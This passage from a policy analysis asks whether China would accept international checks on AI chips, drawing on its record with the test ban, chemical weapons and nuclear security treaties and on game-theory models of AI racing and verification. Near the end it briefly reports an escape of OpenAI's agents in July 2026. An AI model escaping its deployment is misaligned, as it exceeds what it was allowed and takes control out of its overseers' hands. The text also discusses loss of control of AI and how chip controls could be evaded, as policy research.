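But no inspector has ever used these powers in China. On-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and that requires ratification by China, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel, among others. China has not ratified it. According to Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account from the Chinese side, Beijing held firm on two points: this condition and safeguards against the abuse of inspections. China thus agreed to inspections that it could prevent by withholding ratification.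 So far it has cooperated on verification mainly by hosting monitoring stations, such as a seismometer in Lanzhou, which reveal much less about Chinese weapons than an inspector at the test site would. The treaty organisation has certified at least six of these stations, according to CTBTO's *Country Profiles*.

In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to keep promoting ratification. Gallagher reports that China promised more specifically to ratify as soon as the United States does. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, so for more than 25 years China has been able to support the treaty without submitting to its inspections.

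### Image, pressure or conviction

The timing of China's signature of the nuclear test ban treaty suggests that it was calculated. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that China did not want them to finish before 1996 because it wanted to keep testing. By 1996 it was under pressure to stop. Austria's delegate appealed to China as the only country that still intended to test, according to a negotiating record kept by the United Nations. China held its last test on 29 July 1996, according to CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*, and signed eight weeks later.

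The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used the negotiations to study whether Chinese officials had learned to see cooperation as a source of security or had only adapted their tactics to improve China's image and relative power. The same question matters for AI. As Gallagher recounts, Johnston found that China now had a community of arms control experts with links to the foreign groups that had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev. But on evidence up to the autumn of 1995, he expected power politics to prevail. He predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit to a test ban in 1996 if that held back its weapons development.

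China did commit, and this hurt its weapons programme. According to Gallagher, Chinese officials thought that Washington and Moscow, which had begun deep cuts in their arsenals, were moving towards China's view that a small retaliatory force is enough. They also wanted to look responsible to developing countries, and judged that China could deter an attack without more tests. Gallagher doesn't conclude that they had learned to think about arms control as Americans did.

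Others put more weight on pressure or technology. A 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, mentions the theories that China yielded to international opinion or to Japan's partial suspension of aid. Its writer assumed instead that China expected a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary. Zou emphasises that China wanted a peaceful environment for economic development and already had an effective force for self-defence.

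China's later conduct should help separate these explanations, because the hopes behind its signature soon collapsed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Gallagher (2019) found that China had nevertheless kept its promise not to test. If China had signed only for short-term advantage, it would have been tempted to break that promise. But a government that cared only about its image would also have hesitated, because a new test would have revived the criticism it had signed to escape.

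The United States now alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly about this in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the allegation is true, China's restraint ended sooner than Gallagher thought. The two governments have no agreed way to settle the matter because the treaty's inspections are unavailable.

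Fear of nuclear catastrophe plays only a small part in each of these accounts. Gallagher argues that Chinese leaders see little risk of a nuclear attack as long as China can retaliate, and that they value stability mainly for the sake of growth and Party rule. The test ban is therefore weak evidence that fear alone leads China to accept controls. It is better evidence that China will accept a burdensome limit without a direct payment when it thinks the great powers are also restraining themselves and that it already has enough of what is being limited.

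### Inspectors in chemical plants

China has let foreign inspectors much further into its chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires each member to declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals with possible military uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants. China signed the Convention in January 1993, on the first possible day. The OPCW's *la République populaire de Chine* dates China's ratification to 25 April 1997, four days before the Convention came into force.

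By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the government's 2025 white paper on arms control, published by China Daily. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, an average of about 18 a year and more than in any other country. China had a quarter of the world's declared industrial facilities, according to its report on carrying out the Convention in 2015, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*.

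This is the best precedent for checks on declared data centres. Beijing lets inspectors into these plants even though many have trade secrets to protect, so it can't object in principle to foreigners inspecting civilian industry. Inspectors can't shut a plant down remotely. The inspections also meet the condition of reciprocity that Cai Cuihong insists on for AI, because an international body runs them and American plants are subject to the same rules.

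China had unusually strong reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, however. Japanese forces buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and people have found them in more than 120 places. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this the gravest historical issue under the Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the weapons. China therefore feared chemical weapons from experience, but joining also gave it a legal claim on Japan that it could not easily have won another way. The Convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt China's growing chemical industry.

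China gave up little by joining. A state with nuclear weapons hardly needs chemical ones to deter an attack, and a pesticide maker can carry on with its business after the inspectors leave. The industrial inspections also take place at plants that China itself has declared, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand to inspect a site it had not declared, which is the harder problem for chip governance.

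### Bomb-grade fuel and the fear of terrorists

Nuclear terrorism is the closest parallel to a shared fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI. American and Chinese weapons scientists began technical exchanges in 1994, but these ended in 1999, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs and partly blamed the exchanges. China denied the theft, and experts at Stanford University found no evidence that Chinese visitors had abused their access. The attacks of September 2001 gave both governments a new reason to cooperate, as 1619 Education's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017) recounts.

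Part of the danger came from small research reactors that China had supplied to several countries. They ran on uranium enriched to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. Chinese and American scientists spent a decade working out how to run the reactor in Ghana on safer fuel without making it less useful for research. They calculated how much low-enriched uranium would produce the same supply of neutrons, then built a facility in Beijing to test each new core. In July 2017 a Chinese team started up the new core in Ghana, and in late August the old core, which contained about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, went back to China.

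Nigeria followed in 2018. *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel* reports that the new Chinese-made fuel is enriched to 13%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and experts from four countries, including the United States, watched workers pack the old fuel for its flight to China.

American and Nigerian officials described the operation as a way to keep uranium from terrorists. In a statement published with theirs by the US agency involved (NNSA 2018), Liu Yongde of the China Atomic Energy Authority spoke of reducing the risk of proliferation and called the conversion "a concrete measure" to carry out a commitment by Xi. Liu did not mention terrorists. Liu's statement suggests that Xi's commitment helped to get the work done, though one short quotation can't show that China was unconcerned about terrorism.

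The two countries also built a centre to train people in protecting nuclear material. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed on it in January 2011, after the first Nuclear Security Summit, and it opened outside Beijing in March 2016. It can train about 2,000 people a year, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center starts operation* (2016). The United States provided much of the equipment for analysing seized material. The US Department of Energy also obtained an exception to American law to send the centre a small amount of plutonium for calibrating its measurements.

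China had little to lose from this cooperation. It recovered its own uranium, gained equipment and training, and could present itself as a responsible nuclear power. When the centre opened, the physicist Hui Zhang wrote in the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* that the two countries had made great progress in every area except the military, arguably the most important. By 2017, scientists from China's weapons laboratory had still not taken part in the centre's work. A shared fear of terrorists led to useful cooperation, but it did not open the sites most important to either country's security.

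Fear of terrorism also did not protect the cooperation from rivalry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Simon Thorpe of NTI thinks it would be exceedingly difficult for the two countries to build such a centre today. Experts still meet at the existing one, and in July 2026 they agreed that the IAEA should have the money and power to govern the use of AI in nuclear security. The terrorist threat has not gone away, so the decline of the official work suggests that a common enemy is not enough to sustain cooperation when relations are bad.

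### How China came to see proliferation as a danger

China's attitude to the spread of nuclear weapons had changed a great deal before this work began. In the 1980s its new trading companies sold nuclear technology that more established suppliers would not sell, including power plants for Pakistan and research reactors for Iran. Gallagher writes that the government then lacked the motivation, knowledge and legal authority to control such exports.

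According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that US diplomacy played a significant and enduring role as China gradually recognised the dangers of proliferation and then changed its behaviour. On this view, pressure and real concern can both explain the change, because foreign pressure can gradually lead officials to believe in a danger.

In Gallagher's account, China joined the IAEA in 1984 after starting talks with Washington on nuclear trade, and its industry leaders learned the usual export rules at the agency's meetings. As its economy opened up, sanctions hurt more, so it grew more cautious about controversial sales. Washington also made joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for carrying out a 1985 nuclear trade agreement. China did not join until 1992, and Gallagher thinks the commercial benefits would not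 have persuaded it to join without the American and Soviet arms cuts. By then Beijing also saw proliferation, above all by India, as a security problem.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives more credit to cooperation between scientists. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) argues that this cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state. He took part in the history he describes and may overrate what people like him achieved. But he and Gallagher agree that Chinese specialists learned a good deal from working with foreigners.

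Contact with foreign researchers may lead Chinese experts and officials to take loss of control of AI more seriously, as it did with nuclear proliferation. But throughout that earlier change, China also had inducements in the form of trade, technology and the threat of sanctions. It is therefore hard to find a period in which fear of proliferation was China's only motive, and the nuclear record can't show whether fear alone would have been enough for China to accept controls.

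### Why China stays out of arms reduction talks

China's refusal to discuss cuts in its nuclear arsenal is the clearest case against the idea that a shared danger is enough to make it accept controls. On 16 October 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, so asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 (about eight times as many) and Russia 5,420, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.

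Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger. Before meeting Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" over humanity and said that countries should eventually destroy them all. The three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball considers this useful but badly insufficient, because the five recognised nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As with the Lima statement, China endorsed a principle but accepted no new limit.

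American critics often see China's position as an excuse, and it does suit China by leaving it free to build more weapons. But in 1982 China offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and to join talks on further cuts, if the superpowers first stopped these activities and halved their arsenals. Gallagher thinks the superpowers had essentially met these terms by 1996, which helped persuade China to sign the test ban. China did not go on to join talks on reductions, however, so it did only part of what it had offered.

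There are slight signs that China's position is shifting. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian nuclear cuts before China joins in. One omission is weak evidence, especially a month after Mao Ning's remarks. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that Washington has been pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. If China agreed, it would be much harder to argue that China could never admit Americans to a data centre.

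Beijing could easily apply its nuclear argument to chips. McGuire estimated that American companies would produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. That figure compares annual output rather than total stocks, but Chinese officials who reject nuclear limits because the American arsenal is eight times the size of China's would have little reason to accept equal limits on computing power when the gap is 50 to one. They might be more open to checks that don't cap computing power, or to an agreement under which the United States restrained itself first.

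### Where chips differ from bombs and chemicals

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so instruments in other countries can often detect it. A chemical inspector can look for a particular substance. A dangerous training run has no such obvious sign, because the same chips and similar calculations could produce an AI tutor or a hacking tool. To tell the difference, inspectors might need to learn about a developer's code, data or finished model, which are the secrets it most wants to protect.

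A government could also leave some AI chips off its declaration far more easily than it could hide a nuclear test, because there are far more chips. China carried out 46 nuclear tests in 32 years, while ordinary businesses around the world use millions of AI chips.

The economic difference is probably the most important. Nuclear tests have no commercial value, and the chemical weapons treaty permits legitimate products. AI chips support the industries that Xi expects to drive China's growth, so even a modest delay or loss of secrecy could be expensive. In 1996 Chinese leaders could decide that their arsenal was enough to deter an attack and that further tests would add little. They seem unlikely to decide that China has enough computing power, because more of it would keep bringing commercial and scientific gains.

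Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, explains that Chinese strategists worry about falling behind in their understanding of a technology, because a more advanced country could exploit the gap or accidentally harm China. Gallagher sees this as one reason China studies any technology the United States has mastered or is trying to develop. The same worry could make Beijing want to know what American laboratories are doing, but it also gives China a reason to train larger models of its own.

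China's military exchanges with the United States in the 1990s suggest how it might respond to openness about chips outside a treaty. American officers gave detailed briefings and offered visits to sensitive sites, hoping that China would do the same. The Chinese army let senior Americans into some places that none had seen before, but it considered equal openness too dangerous for the weaker side and suspected the visitors of gathering intelligence. Gallagher finds that Chinese experts nevertheless agree that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties. Beijing might therefore reject a voluntary trial visit to a single data centre but still be willing to discuss inspections under a binding treaty that also applied to the United States.

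## When risk reduction alone would make acceptance rational

It is hard to tell from China's past arms control decisions how much its leaders were motivated by fear of a danger, because they usually had little to give up. A simple model can separate these two factors. It can show which combinations of fear, sacrifice and trust would lead a rational government to accept chip governance without another inducement, though not what anyone in Beijing believes.

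### A model with two governments

China and the United States each decide whether to accept controls, meaning some agreed set of checks on AI chips. The chance of an AI catastrophe is p0 if neither accepts, p1 if only one does, and p2 if both do. China would lose L in a catastrophe and C by accepting controls. All five quantities are what China's leaders believe them to be, whether or not they are right.

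If the United States does not take part, China's acceptance lowers the chance of catastrophe from p0 to p1, so China gains if (p0 − p1)L > C. If the United States takes part, China's acceptance lowers the chance from p1 to p2, so China gains if (p1 − p2)L > C.

For illustration, let p0 = 10%, p1 = 8%, p2 = 3% and L = 100. L only sets the scale, so a loss of 4 is 4% as bad as a catastrophe. Acceptance then reduces China's expected loss from catastrophe by 2 if the United States stays out and by 5 if it is in. The reduction is smaller when China accepts alone because the United States remains free to carry on. The table gives China's expected loss, which is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 100, plus C if China accepts.

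| Cost of acceptance (C) | Both accept | Only China accepts | Only the US accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 10 |

At C = 1, China accepts whether or not the United States does. At C = 4, it prefers to accept if the United States does (7 against 8) and to stay out otherwise (10 against 12), so its choice depends on its estimate of q, the chance that the United States will comply. Acceptance is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), which exceeds 4 only if q is above two-thirds.

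At C = 6, China does better by staying out in either case. But if the United States faces the same numbers, both governments would be better off if both accepted (a loss of 9 each) than if neither did (10). At C = 8, China would be worse off under joint acceptance than with no controls, so even complete trust between the two governments would not make acceptance rational.

A treaty could still make acceptance rational when C = 6 if inspectors caught cheating quickly and each government would leave as soon as the other did. China would then in effect be choosing between both accepting and neither accepting. The fall in risk from 10% to 3% is worth 7, which is more than C. Because much of the extra safety comes from American acceptance, that acceptance would not be a side payment, and China could insist on it while still acting on risk reduction alone.

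Reciprocity matters even more if most of the danger comes from American laboratories, as Beijing might well think given the American lead in computing power. For example, American acceptance alone might cut the risk from 10% to 5%, Chinese acceptance alone only to 9%, and both together still to 3%. China's own acceptance is then worth just 1 if the United States refuses and 2 if it accepts, so at C = 4 China would never accept for the direct effect. It would accept only in exchange for American checks, since the whole package is still worth 7.

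The model ignores other countries, treats each government as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and assigns neither side any benefit from winning the AI race. Its most serious simplification is that C stays the same whatever the United States does. If the United States raced ahead while China held back, China would lose far more than it would from inspections alone. If C is 4 when the United States complies and 9 when it doesn't, acceptance brings China a net gain of 1 in the first case and a net loss of 7 in the second. China would then need to be at least 87.5% sure of American compliance, instead of 67%.

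### What acceptance would cost China

Checks could expose what a Chinese data centre is training, for whom and how well. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes chips that check compliance locally, so that foreign regulators would not need details of the work. This would lower C. But the strongest cryptographic version, which proves a claim without revealing anything else, still requires too much computation for most AI workloads.

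A register of data centres is also a list of targets, and the verification hardware could contain a hidden weakness. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses chips with a built-in processor that can verify or enforce agreed rules, and it proposes one answer. Each bloc could supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly falsify the results, but either could presumably stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output. Remote shutdown was one of Beijing's complaints in its dispute with Nvidia.

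How much the rules would slow China's growth depends on what they forbid. Attestation that slowed training by a tenth would be a nuisance, while a ban on larger models would hold back an industry Xi is counting on. The rules might also slow growth for longer than expected, because if changing them requires American consent, they could outlast the danger that justified them.

A frozen American lead is probably the largest cost. A limit that stopped both countries where they stand would leave China behind, possibly for good. If acceptance raised the chance of lasting American dominance by 10 percentage points, and China's leaders thought such dominance half as bad as a catastrophe, C would rise by 0.10 × 50 = 5. That alone would raise C from 1, at which China accepts regardless, to 6, at which it stays out unless a treaty ties the two countries' decisions together.

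Greater fear doesn't necessarily justify accepting these costs, because the benefit depends on how much the controls would reduce the risk to China. A leader who put the risk at 30% without controls and 28% with them would gain only 2 from a joint agreement, while a calmer leader who put it at 10% and 3% would gain 7. Tolerating governance features on the few chips China imports might reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a gain of 0.1 would not justify even a cost of 1.

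Better verification makes American compliance more likely, reduces the danger from hidden projects, and shortens the time for which China could be the only one complying. But this protection may not last, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models an agreement to pause the most advanced AI development. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the later a country cheated, the faster it could reach the frontier where development stopped, and the less time the other would have to respond. Deterring this requires more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

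In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months to catch up. Voluntary cooperation holds until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring takes half the resources, but never starts if monitoring takes twice the resources. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's growing chip supply could therefore reduce its resentment of a frozen lead while making an agreement harder to police. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the loss of security from being watched, which Beijing would probably mind most.

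### The fear of being the only one to comply

The case of C = 4 is an old problem in the study of war, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes through Rousseau's stag hunt. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to. At C = 6 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather cheat even if it knew the other would cooperate. Jervis points out that the two games can look much alike when repeated indefinitely, because each side would then give up the power to cheat if the other had to do so too.

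Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives states apart more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that couldn't has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Leaders also can't bind their successors, so even a sincere partner may change its mind. The argument applies to both Beijing and Washington. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite an interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, was unsure about pausing AI even if its risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

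Officials can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, then recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would. A Chinese or American official who compares only racing with falling behind overlooks the same option.

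The stag hunt, though, assumes that governments would be content with a freeze. Beijing's refusal to discuss nuclear cuts suggests that it would see an AI freeze as a loss, even if it trusted Washington to comply.

### How bad losing to the United States would be

Supporters of strict controls can reply that extinction is so bad that it outweighs every disadvantage. In the model, they are right as long as C does not change. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, acceptance would be worth 20 or 50, and China would accept at C = 8 whatever the United States did. But a government that regards American dominance as nearly as bad as extinction would assign a higher value to C as well as L.

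*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where a team can raise its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Each team's attitude toward its rivals is represented by a level of "enmity" from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams that know each other's abilities, with skill and risk-taking equally important, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster at full enmity and 42% at half.

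In the model, teams also take fewer risks when nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. In the same example, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% at full enmity, and from 42% to zero at half enmity. Chip inspections could therefore speed up the race if they revealed that a rival was close behind. This concern is weaker for checks that reveal only whether a developer is following the rules. The model doesn't include an agreement that teams could join, so it is more useful for explaining why China might want one than for predicting whether China would sign.

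China's level of enmity is hard to estimate. Beijing has lived with American leadership in AI for years and still asks for cooperation, which suggests it doesn't consider every American success a disaster. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be different, because the winner's lead might become permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who feared after Germany's defeat that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

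*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares leaders' fear of the technology with their fear of each other, in a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When leaders consider a loss of control bad enough relative to the prize for winning, both countries prefer to pause. When they consider it moderately bad, as at C = 4, each country will pause only if it trusts the other. When the countries are nearly level and fear each other more than the technology, both race.

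Roussel and colleagues also find a case that a symmetrical model misses, in which the leading country pauses because it has more to lose from haste and the lagging one races because it sees a brief chance to overtake. American restraint could then make China less willing to accept controls, unless that restraint depended on China's own. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising worldwide, citing opinion polls and open letters by researchers, but this is weak evidence of the views of the few Chinese officials who would decide. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

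### Inspections under the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would pause voluntarily, because armies want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain governments instead, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the United States tried to build superintelligence first, China would face ruin whether the Americans lost control of it or kept it, so China would not "sit idle". It could steal plans, corrupt the training process, disrupt the cooling of data centres or, as a last resort, attack them with missiles. The United States could do the same to China.

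The threat would also give each government a reason to accept inspections, because a country that could prove its data centres were running ordinary services would be less likely to be attacked. If staying out exposed China to a 10% chance of sabotage, with a loss of 30, accepting would avoid an expected loss of 3 and effectively reduce a C of 6 to 3. China would then accept if it thought the United States was more than one-third likely to comply.

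Fear of American sabotage is a different motive from fear of a shared catastrophe, though, and it would disappear if China learned to protect its data centres. It could also make China less willing to accept inspections, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its sites. The state security minister's warning about Mythos fits the first half of the argument, but there is no public sign that Beijing has threatened American data centres or offered inspections to protect its own.

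Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to describing a purely shared interest when they discuss terrorists. They want governments to track AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. They think the United States could urge China to safeguard its own chips, much as Washington once helped Russia secure nuclear material. But China could safeguard its chips without accepting foreign checks.

### Which side has more reason to sign

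Aarne and Petrie ask when a government would break an agreement it had already joined. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both catastrophe and losing the race a value of 0. A government that cheats first gains only if it wins and avoids catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1,

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to cheat wins. With a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating pays only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. At a risk above one-third, it never pays. (Their text puts that threshold at 1/U(W), which would be two-thirds here, but their inequality gives one-third.)

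Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from it and would rather stay out, unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. A laggard with a 20% chance expects only 0.27 and should be eager to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader in. If China is the laggard, Beijing would be the one offering concessions to Washington, the opposite of what most participants in the debate assume.

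China's eagerness for talks fits this picture somewhat, but in the model an agreement preserves a balance that both sides value equally. China may value a permanent second place at only 0.6. It would still sign if it expected to lose the race, since 0.6 is more than 0.27. If it thought its chances were even, it would not sign, because the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is more than 0.6. Beijing's willingness to turn away Nvidia chips to help its own industry suggests that it expects to narrow the gap. Aarne and Petrie also concede that governments would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than it is under their numbers.

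They consider two ways to make an agreement fairer to a country that is behind. The leader could promise never to build weapons that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would let it keep its technological advantage. Or the agreement could preserve the balance of power by capping total computing power, sharing the best models or giving each bloc a veto over larger training runs. They expect leaders to prefer the first approach and laggards the second. A cap or a mutual veto would still be restraint, but access to American models would be an inducement, so if China demanded it, risk reduction would not be its only motive.

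It also matters whether chips only report what they are doing or enforce the rules themselves. If they only report, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so the cheater gains little. If they enforce the rules, a government that secretly found a way around them could gain a lead while its rival's chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable. That favours attestation and metering over expiring licences, which China would probably object to most anyway.

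### Whether understanding the danger would be enough

The most demanding published proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of the estimated total for Grok 4, and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24, would be over the limit. Governments would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and the treaty would restrict research that could make these limits useless. The halt might last for decades.

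Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, risking leaks of secrets through inspections and ceding the American lead. Beijing could easily fear instead that the treaty would make that lead permanent. Each government might therefore believe that the halt favoured the other.

They write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. This is the purest version of the claim that risk reduction is a sufficient motive, and it is hard to test because any refusal could mean that leaders had not yet understood the danger. Chinese leaders have become more explicit about the danger since mid-2025, but their main statements propose no limits on computing power. Cai Cuihong's position shows another gap in the argument,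 since someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject a treaty because of who writes its rules.

The staged version of the treaty is more realistic. It would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions as political support grew, so China would not have to accept them all at once. But Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, and early stages that rely on voluntary declarations would do little to remove that suspicion.

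### Whether domestic rules could do the job more cheaply

The best argument against acceptance may be that China can make its own laboratories safer without admitting foreign inspectors. Strict domestic rules might reduce the risk from 10% to 8%, as accepting controls alone would, and China might lose only about 1 by adopting them. China would then have no reason to accept foreign checks unless the United States did something in return, because the inspectors would add no safety.

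The argument could hold even between two cautious governments. If both regulated strictly without checking on each other and brought the risk down to 5%, foreign checks would reduce it by only another two percentage points, which would not justify a cost of 4. The parallel measures that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would be better.

It fails if either government doubts the other's rules. If China regulated strictly and the United States did not, the risk would stay at 8%, and a verified agreement that lowered it to 3% would be worth 5. Trump's opposition to strong regulation gives Beijing some reason to expect that the United States would not regulate strictly. Domestic rules can also backfire when the other country keeps racing. In Gan's example, a monthly cap on risk makes the leading country's laboratories safer but raises the danger to the world, because it slows the leader late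 in the race and lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

China's domestic rules do little to protect it from an AI accident in California, and the strongest case for accepting chip checks depends on how much Beijing fears such an accident.

### How a visible disaster could change the calculation

A disaster that killed people but left governments intact could change these numbers within days. If it led Chinese leaders to double all three probabilities, to 20%, 16% and 6%, acceptance would be worth 4 if the United States stayed out and 10 if it joined. At C = 6, where China would previously have refused whatever the United States did, it would now accept if it thought American compliance more than one-third likely. At C = 8, where it would also have refused, the threshold would be two-thirds, the same as at C = 4 before the disaster.

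The same disaster could also raise C by showing how powerful AI had become. If leaders concluded that falling behind was more dangerous than they had thought, and C rose to 11, China would again stay out unless a treaty tied its decision to the American one. The cause would also matter, because after an accident in an American laboratory, Beijing would want checks on American chips but might see less need for checks on its own. An attack that China blamed on the United States could end talks.

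A shared fear of catastrophe would not make China and the United States trust each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) imagine a "warning shot" in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. Both countries would like to stop, but each worries that the other will go on. They agree to limit the size of training runs, but still need a way to verify that both are doing so.

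The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a much smaller test, since it caused no mass harm. Two months later the two governments agreed on their incident channel, but neither asked for inspections. The attacks of September 2001 led to more practical cooperation on nuclear security, though China's most sensitive weapons sites stayed closed. Both cases suggest that alarmed governments first adopt measures that reveal little, and that only a far worse event would make them open data centres to inspectors.

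Timing is another difficulty, because hardened chip features would take years to arrive, while political attention might fade in months. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with very strict rules after a major incident and loosening them as researchers learn which uses are safe. New chips with built-in rules would first go to data centres that run approved models, and advanced research would pause until enough of these chips were available. Governments would thus be asked to accept the heaviest restrictions when they were most afraid. But if both governments had to approve each loosening, China would have to trust Washington not to keep the strict rules in place.

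Inspectors could start much sooner, but the two governments would first have to agree on who inspects which sites and what they may see, while each suspected the other of exploiting the crisis. An incident is more likely to lead to chip checks if technical experts from both countries have already worked out those terms.
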